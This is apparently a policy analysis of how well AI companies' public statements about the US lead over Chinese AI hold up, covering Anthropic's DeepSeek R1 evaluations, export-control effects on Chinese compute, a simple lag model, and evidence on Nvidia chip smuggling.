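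No Chinese lab appears to have published a comparable record of its unreleased models or given an outside evaluator the access that METR had. Outsiders know about those models mostly from press reports and remarks by the labs' staff.

When Chinese labs publish their models' weights, outsiders can test those models more directly. DeepSeek released the pretrained version of V3 as well as the finished one, so anyone with enough hardware can measure its loss on any text. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that for their latest models. But open weights cover only the models a lab chose to release, and the release date doesn't show when the lab finished a model.

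That missing date also affects estimates of the American lead over China. If Chinese labs released models one month after finishing them and American labs waited three, a public lag of seven months would mean a true lag of nine. If the delays were reversed, the true lag would be five.

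## How well do developers' statements about the lead hold up?

Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly told US officials that American AI is ahead of Chinese AI, but not by much. Independent measurements mostly support this. The companies' more specific claims are less reliable, including several in the written answers Jack Clark of Anthropic sent to a House committee in September 2025.

### What the companies told officials

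At a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked four technology executives whether the United States was ahead of China in AI and by how much. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that American models were the best in the world, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are" but thought the lead was "not a huge amount of time". In his opening statement that morning, he had said that America was leading in AI "so significantly", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). These statements can both be true if a few months matter a great deal, but they leave different impressions. Altman also told the senators that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous", an argument that sounds stronger if China is close.

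In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on June 25, 2025, Jack Clark said that both versions of DeepSeek's R1 were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He described the tests behind that estimate and urged the government to run its own. He had made a similar case for government testing at the UN Security Council in July 2023, where he spoke about safety and oversight rather than about which country was ahead.

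*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript of the June hearing, also records Clark saying that China was "multiple years" behind the leading Taiwanese and Dutch companies in making advanced chips. Tests of AI models can't check this claim because it is about factories. When Representative Ashley Hinson asked how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest in shaping AI policy, Clark didn't mention the company's financial stake and replied that it had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology people could rely on.

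In his written answers of September 10, Clark added that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead "from 18 to 6 months".

Anthropic's later statements were vaguer about the length of the lead. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2, 2025, that the United States "currently leads at the frontier" and that distillation helped Chinese labs stay "right on our heels" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He did not estimate the lead in models in months, but he said the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as China's best domestic chips and that manufacturers produced far more of the American chips, "likely by two orders of magnitude".

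In a memo to the House committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and new methods of hiding them. OpenAI also released the memo publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

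Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, put American models "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". It argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

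### How Anthropic arrived at six months

The "6" in Clark's "from 18 to 6" is better documented than the "18". Anthropic tested R1, released in January 2025, and its May update, R1-0528, with tests it also uses to check its own models for dangerous abilities. In some tests, the model had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. In another, it had to write code to speed up the training of a second AI model. Others covered designing pathogens and troubleshooting biological lab procedures.

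Clark published some of the scores:

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Earlier Claude model | Claude model from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup in training another model | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (3.6 Sonnet, October 2024) | 200% (Opus 4) |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | Over 80 (Sonnet 4) |

He judged the original R1 about comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven months older. That lag is close enough to "about 6 months". For R1-0528, the lag depends on the test. On the test that measured speedup, Claude 3.6 Sonnet produced three times the speedup of R1-0528 despite being seven months older, so the lag was more than seven months. The two models were closer on ten difficult hacking challenges, where the Claude model was ahead on six.

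All the comparisons in the testimony are with Claude models. Leaving out other American labs didn't exaggerate the American lead, because if one of them had reached R1's level before Anthropic did, the lead would have been longer than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

Six months also falls within the four-to-14-month range Epoch AI found for China as a whole since 2023. But Epoch's index ranks individual models differently than Clark did. It gives R1 139.3 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Clark called comparable, 130. The difference equals more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. Clark told the committee that R1-0528 was "notably less capable", but Epoch scores it at 141.8, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.6.

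Clark explained results like these by saying that R1-0528 looked close to the frontier on some public evaluations but not on Anthropic's held-out tests. This is plausible, and CAISI later found a similar gap between public and held-out tests for V4 Pro. But Anthropic's tests could also favor Claude, because a company naturally builds its models with its own tests in mind.

Outsiders can't settle this by rerunning the tests, because Anthropic did not publish the questions. Clark said developers could otherwise train on them, which is a good reason to withhold them, and publishing questions about pathogens would carry its own risks. The best check would be for a government lab to run similar private tests on R1 and on the Claude models of the time.

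Clark reported that R1 did better than the newest Claude models on the hardest questions about biological weapons, which was one exception to the general trend. Reporting it makes his account somewhat more credible, though the result also made R1 sound dangerous, which suited his argument for tighter controls.

### Where the 18 months came from

The 18-month figure is much harder to trace. Clark wrote that Anthropic's "assessment of R1" found that the lead had narrowed from 18 months to six. Testing R1 can show how far behind R1 was, but to measure how far behind China had been before R1, Anthropic would have needed to test an earlier Chinese model, and Clark named none. His June testimony covers the same tests in more detail but doesn't give an 18-month figure.

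The tests Clark mentioned in September don't help check the 18-month lead either, because he gave no scores and no date for the lead. The tests included GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Both are public, so an outsider could still use them to compare R1 with older models.

An 18-month lead just before R1 would mean China's best model in January 2025 was only about as good as America's best model in July 2023, roughly the level of GPT-4. But a Chinese model had already passed GPT-4 in May 2024, when the lag in Epoch AI's comparison peaked at 14 months. DeepSeek then released V3, the model underlying R1, in December 2024.

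Differences in method could explain some of the gap between 14 and 18:

- Anthropic may have used security tests like the ones it gave R1, on which Chinese models could have been further behind than on Epoch's benchmarks.
- Anthropic may have used a stricter matching rule than Epoch's one-point allowance.
- Anthropic may have counted unreleased American models, which would account for the difference if American labs held models back four months longer than Chinese labs did.

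If the third explanation is right, the two figures may not be comparable. Clark measured the six-month lead at R1's release, apparently against Claude models that were already public. If the 18-month figure included unreleased models and the six-month figure did not, part of the narrowing would come from the change of method.

The figure may also have been a common estimate rather than a measurement. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said people often spoke of a gap of "one or two years" between Chinese and American AI. The midpoint of that range is 18 months. Clark cited the interview elsewhere in his answers but did not link it to this figure.

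Clark was probably right that DeepSeek caught up quickly. Epoch's lab-by-lab figures show DeepSeek about 12 months behind in December 2024 and about two months behind in January 2025. That ten-month drop is close to Clark's 12, although it includes the release of V3 as well as R1. But Clark's starting point of 18 months is higher than Epoch's 12, and a committee that hears it may think the United States once had a lead of a year and a half.

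"Temporarily" is also questionable, because by Clark's own measurements the lead had not recovered between January and May. In the same answer, he wrote that R1-0528 was again about six months behind in most of the areas Anthropic tested.

### The "4x" figure

To support his claim that a lack of chips was holding DeepSeek back, Clark wrote that Liang had admitted "earlier this year" that the company "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage". He linked to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview with Liang.

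The date is wrong. The interview first appeared in July 2024, 14 months before Clark's answer and half a year before R1's release. The error may have come from a January 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, which Clark cited for the same figure in another answer.

The meaning is wrong too. The interviewer had asked what caused the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Liang estimated that China's best labs might need twice as much computing power as the world's best because of how their models were structured and trained, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. He said that together this made "four times more computing power". He was comparing efficiency, and he meant China's best labs in general.

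Suppose an American lab can train a model on 10,000 chips. Under Liang's estimate, a Chinese lab would need 40,000 chips to get the same result in the same time. If it also faced a fourfold chip shortage, it would have only 2,500, a sixteenth of what it needed. Congress can affect the chip shortage by changing export rules, but a lab can close the efficiency gap with better methods, which Liang said DeepSeek was trying to do.

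Clark described the figure more accurately in the same document when he told Representative Seth Moulton that Chinese labs needed up to four times more computing power to match American ones. The mistake appears in his reply to Representative Haley Stevens, where it supports a request to cut off DeepSeek's access to infrastructure.

In Clark's defense, Liang also complained about the chip ban in the same interview. An efficiency gap makes a chip shortage worse. Chips also help labs become more efficient because researchers need computing power to test new methods, as Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper.

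Liang's later remarks also support Clark's broader point. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he said that the largest AI models used roughly ten times as many parameters at once as China's most advanced ones. He added that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large, even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. That suggests a lack of money had become a constraint, in addition to the export ban. So Clark had good grounds for saying that DeepSeek was short of computing power, but the "4x" figure doesn't measure the shortage.

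### What DeepSeek's slow releases show

Clark also wrote that DeepSeek had released no major model since R1, and that this "likely stems from compute limitations" made worse by export controls. DeepSeek had released V3.1 three weeks earlier, but it scored slightly below R1 on Epoch AI's index, so "major" is a fair qualification. The scores below are Epoch's, with V4 Pro's taken from a later version of the index.

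| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.3 |
| V3, March update | March 24, 2025 | 136.5 |
| R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 141.8 |
| V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | 138.5 |
| V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 144.6 |
| V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 |

DeepSeek's progress did slow. Its best score rose by 5.3 points between R1 and V3.2, which came out a little over ten months later. At the frontier's usual pace of 15 points a year, it would have risen by about 13. OpenAI had passed V3.2's level with o3 seven and a half months before V3.2 came out.

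The cause is less clear, because Alibaba faces the same American chip rules as DeepSeek, yet in July 2025 it released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, well above anything DeepSeek had at the time. So by the time Clark wrote his answer, DeepSeek was no longer a good stand-in for Chinese AI.

Clark could reply that Alibaba had better access to chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba trains its flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. If Alibaba was already doing so in mid-2025, the contrast with DeepSeek would support the idea that chips matter. But Alibaba's access would also mean that the controls had left a large gap.

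V4 Pro's release doesn't settle the matter either. The model might have come out sooner without the controls. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips that the rules ban from sale to China. If those reports are right, V4 Pro doesn't show what DeepSeek could do without evading the controls.

Anthropic's argument for export controls needs a clearer test. When DeepSeek was slow, Clark took it as a sign that the controls worked. When Chinese labs stayed close, Anthropic blamed smuggling, overseas data centers and distillation, and asked for tighter controls. Chhabra likewise planned to tell senators that the rules on chipmaking equipment were "working but not well enough", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025). These claims could all be true, but legislators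 should ask what result would have persuaded the company that the controls were failing, or that they were already tight enough.

### The other statements

The companies' remaining claims vary in how easily outsiders can check them:

| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2025: the lead is "not a huge amount of time" | Supported | Epoch AI finds a lag of months, though the wording is vague |
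| Chhabra, December 2025: the United States leads at the frontier | Supported | Every top model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American |
| Chhabra, December 2025: chips four times as capable, in about 100 times the quantity | Doubtful | A later Anthropic figure implies a much smaller advantage |
| OpenAI, February 2026: DeepSeek distills its models | Uncheckable by outsiders | The main evidence is in OpenAI's records |
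| Anthropic, May 2026: the lead is at least several months | Supported | CAISI had just estimated about eight |
| Anthropic, May 2026: a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 | Uncheckable until then | It is a conditional forecast |

Anthropic's May statement also fits DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 was three to six months behind.

Chhabra's chip figures don't fit well with what his company published five months later. If American chips are four times as capable and 100 times as numerous, they provide about 400 times as much computing power. But Anthropic's 2028 paper cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which means Nvidia would produce 25 times as much as Huawei.

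The comparisons differ. Chhabra was writing in 2025 and counted all American designs, including Google's and Amazon's. He also compared each country's best chips, while total output includes weaker ones. But to turn 25 into 400, all American chips together would have to provide 16 times as much computing power as Nvidia's alone. His footnote cites testimony by two Commerce Department officials, Jeffrey Kessler and Howard Lutnick, so a senator checking the figures would have to start there.

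OpenAI is well placed to detect distillation because it can see which accounts query its models and how. Outsiders can't see this, so they have to rely on the company's description. Other American labs have made similar accusations. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. Reports from several companies are better evidence than a report from one, but all of the companies benefit from the claim. Mahmood (2026) noted in testimony to the House committee that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. That isn't an admission of distillation, since external data could come from many places.

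The accusations, even if all true, don't show how much distillation has helped. To find out, a researcher could train two copies of a model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare the results.

The 12-to-24-month goal is the most ambitious figure in Anthropic's paper, and Anthropic doesn't explain there how it arrived at that range. The upper end is ten months longer than the longest lag Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Legislators should treat the goal as an aspiration, distinct from the "several months" Anthropic gives for the current lead.

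In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that economies and militaries have taken decades to absorb technologies like electricity, so a lead of a year or two may matter less than Anthropic thinks. He also doubts that Chinese labs depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic claims. A commenter on the article replied that Ding hadn't taken seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a short time. If it does, even a short lead could be valuable. Ding mostly disagrees with Anthropic about how much a lead matters, and he doesn't dispute its estimate of the current lead.

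## What have export controls done to Chinese AI?

American export controls have left Chinese labs with fewer and weaker AI chips than they want, and the evidence for that is good. It is much harder to show how much this has delayed Chinese models, because that depends on what would have happened without the controls.

A claim that the controls delay Chinese AI has three steps: the controls leave China with fewer or worse chips, so its labs have less total computing power, so their models are weaker or arrive later. The effect can weaken at any step. A lab that can't buy chips may rent them abroad, and a lab with little computing power may find methods that need less of it.

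### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Analysts compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On those estimates, Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, with 26 times the total computing power.

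Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Feith cited an estimate of 1% to 2%, measured against all American production.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI assumes that the version with the fastest memory costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times the arithmetic speed per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore probably a bigger handicap in training models, which depends more on arithmetic speed, than in serving users, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

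Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will have Chinese-made HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

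There is strong evidence that export controls caused this shortage. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei used foreign parts while it could get them. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, because the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019, in coordination with Washington.

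### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with Nvidia's chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all the sources in early 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
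| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI services would need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not consult each other first. But both estimates are rough, and Corvino acknowledged that their errors might have canceled out.

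China's total is about a seventh (14%) of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had produced worldwide. Other figures for China's share are lower because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72% in the United States. A witness could defend 5%, 10% or 14%, so a useful question is whether the figure includes rented and smuggled chips.

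China also has less computing power in any one place, which matters for large training runs. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

Chinese companies have been short of computing power for years. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Chinese tech firms were rationing their AI services because they didn't have enough chips. Nearly two years later, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described major developers and cloud companies throttling services and raising prices. One of them, Zhipu AI, had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of the previous level.

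The November 2026 rule on rented computing power prompted new warnings from Chinese companies. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. These statements are fairly credible because investors don't like hearing them, although blaming a foreign government is also a convenient way to excuse a late product.

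Yicai Global reported that, in leaked minutes of a meeting with DeepSeek's investors, Liang Wenfeng attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including talent and model capabilities, to computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. But Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused a later funding round partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that he said something close to this.

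A founder who is raising money has a reason to say that he lacks only resources. Liang also seems to have given the same investors a different explanation. According to The Low Down's unofficial translation of the meeting, he said the gap in the later stages of training was mainly in high-quality labeled data. He said the limit on how fast DeepSeek could expand its labeling "isn't set by money or cards", meaning chips.

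Rationing doesn't prove that export controls are to blame, either, because demand for computing power was growing faster than supply everywhere. Caixin noted that Anthropic had stopped supporting some outside tools on its subscriptions that April because they used too much computing power, and that TSMC could not make enough advanced chips for its American customers.

In August 2025, however, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. Huawei sells those chips, and eight months later many of its potential customers were rationing their services.

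### When Washington loosened the rules

The US government has twice allowed sales to China of a chip it had previously blocked, the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in December. If only US rules had been keeping these chips out, Chinese companies should have bought many of them once the rules changed.

Chinese buyers had bought about 1.5 million H20s before the halt in April 2025, by ChinaTalk's estimate, but sales barely resumed after they became legal again. Over the same year, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. The ban was too short to show any effect on models, but the weak sales afterward suggest that lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily restore the market.

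The H200 is a better test because it is a much stronger chip, but none had reached China by April 2026. Caixin reported severe rationing that month. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, inferred in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Beijing was willing to accept shortages to promote Chinese chipmakers.

Later events support him. Kok and colleagues reported that by November, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that shipment would have added about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power inside China. American controls therefore did not cause all of China's shortage in 2026.

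But once Beijing let some H200s in, Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion on licensed Nvidia chips in a single quarter, so the episode doesn't show that they can do without Nvidia. Beijing's reluctance may also be partly a response to earlier American controls, since a government whose supply has been cut off has good reason not to depend on it again. If so, the controls would be an indirect cause of the shortage even after Washington relaxed them.

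### Why the lag alone proves little

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls, and the lag between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the controls' effect.

Chinese labs would probably have trailed US labs in computing power even without export controls, because they have less money. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Labs can also fall far behind without being subject to controls, as Mistral and Meta did, even though Meta is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

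The lag is also shorter than it would have been under effective controls, partly because China bought chips before the October 2023 rules. According to the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), labs have kept using earlier generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. Those chips could therefore remain useful into 2027. They include the H800s on which DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, as Allen explained in testimony to the House science committee, and it was about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. R1 is therefore evidence that the first rules were too loose, but it doesn't show what a lab could do under strict ones.

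Smuggling and renting also weaken the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Distillation also helps Chinese labs, although Chan doubts that it explains most of their progress, because they have published real innovations of their own.

### How many months a shortage should cost

A simple model shows how long a lag a given shortage would produce if computing power were the only difference between two labs. It uses effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leading lab's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and a second lab always has a kth as much. The second lab reaches the leader's current level once its own effective compute has grown k-fold, so:

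lag in years = ln k / ln g

The growth rate, g, combines improvements in training methods with increases in computing power. In their work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. If labs never increased the computing power they used, g would be 6. But in 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Multiplying six by the lower figure, four, gives a g of 24.

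With a fourfold shortage, the lag is about nine months at sixfold growth and five months at 24-fold growth. The true growth rate, g, may lie in between. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grew at that pace, g would be 15.

| Shortage (k) | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
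| 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4-fold | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6-fold | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 12-fold | 17 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 20 months | 13 months | 11 months |

As the table shows, AI is improving so quickly that even a severe shortage of computing power sets a lab back only months. A lab with a sixth of its rival's computing power, roughly China's position as a country, would be seven to 12 months behind. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. This short lag doesn't prove that the controls have failed, though critics sometimes argue that it does.

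But the model doesn't prove that the controls work, because it gives the same lag whatever caused the shortage. Suppose lack of money alone would have left Chinese labs with a third as much computing power as American labs, and the controls then cut that to a sixth. The controls would be responsible only for that last halving, which adds three to five months to the lag.

The table also casts doubt on the expectation that tighter controls would produce a very long lead. Chris McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations article on DeepSeek V4 that closing the loopholes could open a lead of years. In this model, a two-year lead requires a shortage of g squared, which is 36-fold at the slowest growth rate here and 576-fold at the fastest. Even Anthropic's lower target of 12 months would require a shortage of six- to 24-fold.

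For the same reason, the November rule may have little visible effect on the lag. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centers supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. If China lost all of that and replaced none of it, its shortage would become about 1.4 times as large, and the lag would eventually grow by one to two and a half months. Changing the rule for matching models can change the measured lag by more than that. The November rule would have a larger effect if Chinese companies would otherwise have rented much more computing power overseas, as IFP expected.

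The leaked DeepSeek minutes provide a loose check on the model. They put the company 12 to 18 months behind the leading American labs, with about a twentieth of their computing power. The model's estimate for a shortage of that size is 11 to 20 months. But the minutes are unconfirmed, and DeepSeek's technical report had put V4 only three to six months behind.

The model leaves out a lot:

- **Methods:** It assumes that both labs train equally efficiently. If the follower's methods are also half as efficient, its shortage of effective compute doubles.
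- **Use of chips:** It applies to the computing power a lab spends on developing models, while national totals include chips that serve customers. A lab can protect its training runs by rationing its users, in which case the shortage would show up in its service more than in its models. DeepSeek, for example, admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.
- **Shortcuts:** It ignores distillation.
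- **Timing:** It assumes a constant shortage. If the shortage suddenly doubled, the lag would take time to reach its new length.

### What economists have measured

Economists have better evidence about the controls' effects on companies than about their effects on AI models. In the New York Fed staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target, and showed no sign of replacing them with customers at home or in friendly countries. Together, the suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

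The study is decent evidence that export controls cost American firms money. But it covers controls on many kinds of goods, so it can't show how much the restrictions on AI chips have cost them, and it doesn't measure Chinese AI.

The usual way to measure a new rule's effect is to compare how affected and unaffected firms changed after it. That would be hard to do for Chinese labs, because only a few are at the frontier and they all face the same American rules. American labs make a poor comparison group too, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to them instead.

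### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

The best argument against the controls is that, as Chan told the House committee, they have slowed China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chipmaking in the longer term. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but in his view the American restrictions turned that goal into a national emergency program. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of it. Labs that once had little reason to use Huawei's chips now help improve its software.

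American companies lose customers in the process and may not get them back. The November rule strengthened this argument. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports that shares in Chinese chip suppliers surged in the days after the rule. Higher share prices make it easier for those companies to raise money for new factories.

Feith gave senators the best reply, which was that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it hardly needs controls as a reason to build its own industry. He said Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in AI chips, where China does face controls, and argued that relaxing them would only subsidize China's effort. He also pointed out that Chinese firms work hard to smuggle controlled chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they had good substitutes.

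Market share is weak evidence for either side. If imports stop, Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market rises to 100% even if they make no more chips than before. Output is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Huawei's production is set to nearly double from 800,000 chips in 2025, but the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is growing so fast that Huawei's is probably shrinking as a percentage of it.

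Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment and memory limit what Huawei can supply. For now, supply is the bottleneck. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. When factories are full, extra demand can't raise output much until new ones open. So the controls could well speed up self-sufficiency, but most of the effect would come years later.

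Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than China in 2030 under different policies. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies are allowed to rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the tighter scenario, Washington restricts renting, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The last column below applies the lag formula, assuming growth of between 24-fold and sixfold a year.

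| US policy | China's chip production | US computing power relative to China's | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows slowly | 5 times | 6 to 11 months |
| Looser | Grows quickly | 3 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Tighter | Grows slowly | 17 times | 11 to 19 months |
| Tighter | Grows quickly | 5 times | 6 to 11 months |

If China's chip production would grow at the same pace under either policy, tighter controls lengthen the lag by two to eight months. But if the tighter controls themselves make production grow quickly, the ratio in 2030 is five under either policy, and the United States gains nothing in that year. It would still gain earlier, in 2027, when Rhodium estimates that tighter controls would double the ratio from six to 12.

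Much of the disagreement between Chan and Feith is therefore about how strongly Chinese chip production responds to American policy, which nobody has measured well. Chinese output of HBM in 2027 and 2028 should provide some evidence, since the foreign stockpile will be gone by then. But Epoch AI already expects a steep increase, so a large increase alone wouldn't show that the latest controls had caused it.

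## How well did Nvidia's statements about smuggling and Huawei hold up?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In December 2026, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The first statement was wrong when he made it. His narrower claim that one large customer, Megaspeed, did not divert chips remains unproven. His claims about Huawei's position in the Chinese market hold up better than his claims about Huawei's chips.

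### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei on May 17, 2025, that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Fortune. He argued that Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell systems, at nearly two tons, were too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. His statement supported a decision that helped Nvidia. The Trump administration had just decided to drop the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had designed partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

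Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* read his claim as being about Grace Blackwell chips specifically, which would make it easier to defend, but he said "any AI chip". His reasons were also weak. A two-ton system can cross a border as ordinary freight if the paperwork names a false buyer, and a shell company set up to place a few orders has little to lose by breaking the rules.

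Reports of smuggling were already public, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later reminded Huang that the *New York Times* had covered the subject on its front page. A criminal case has since confirmed that smuggling was happening at the time. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Huang may not have known about Hsu, but he could have limited his claim to saying that Nvidia itself had found no evidence.

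### How many chips, and how anyone knows

A month after Huang's remark, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's estimate from early 2026 was equivalent to 452,000 H100s, with a lower bound of 194,000. It isn't directly comparable to the CNAS figure because it covers computing power accumulated over several years.

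The ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Investigators can instead compare the chips a company bought with the chips an auditor finds, or the electricity its servers would need with the electricity available where they are supposed to be. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) applies the second method to OBON, a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The mismatch suggests that many of the servers went elsewhere, but it can't show where. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so this analysis and that estimate aren't fully independent.

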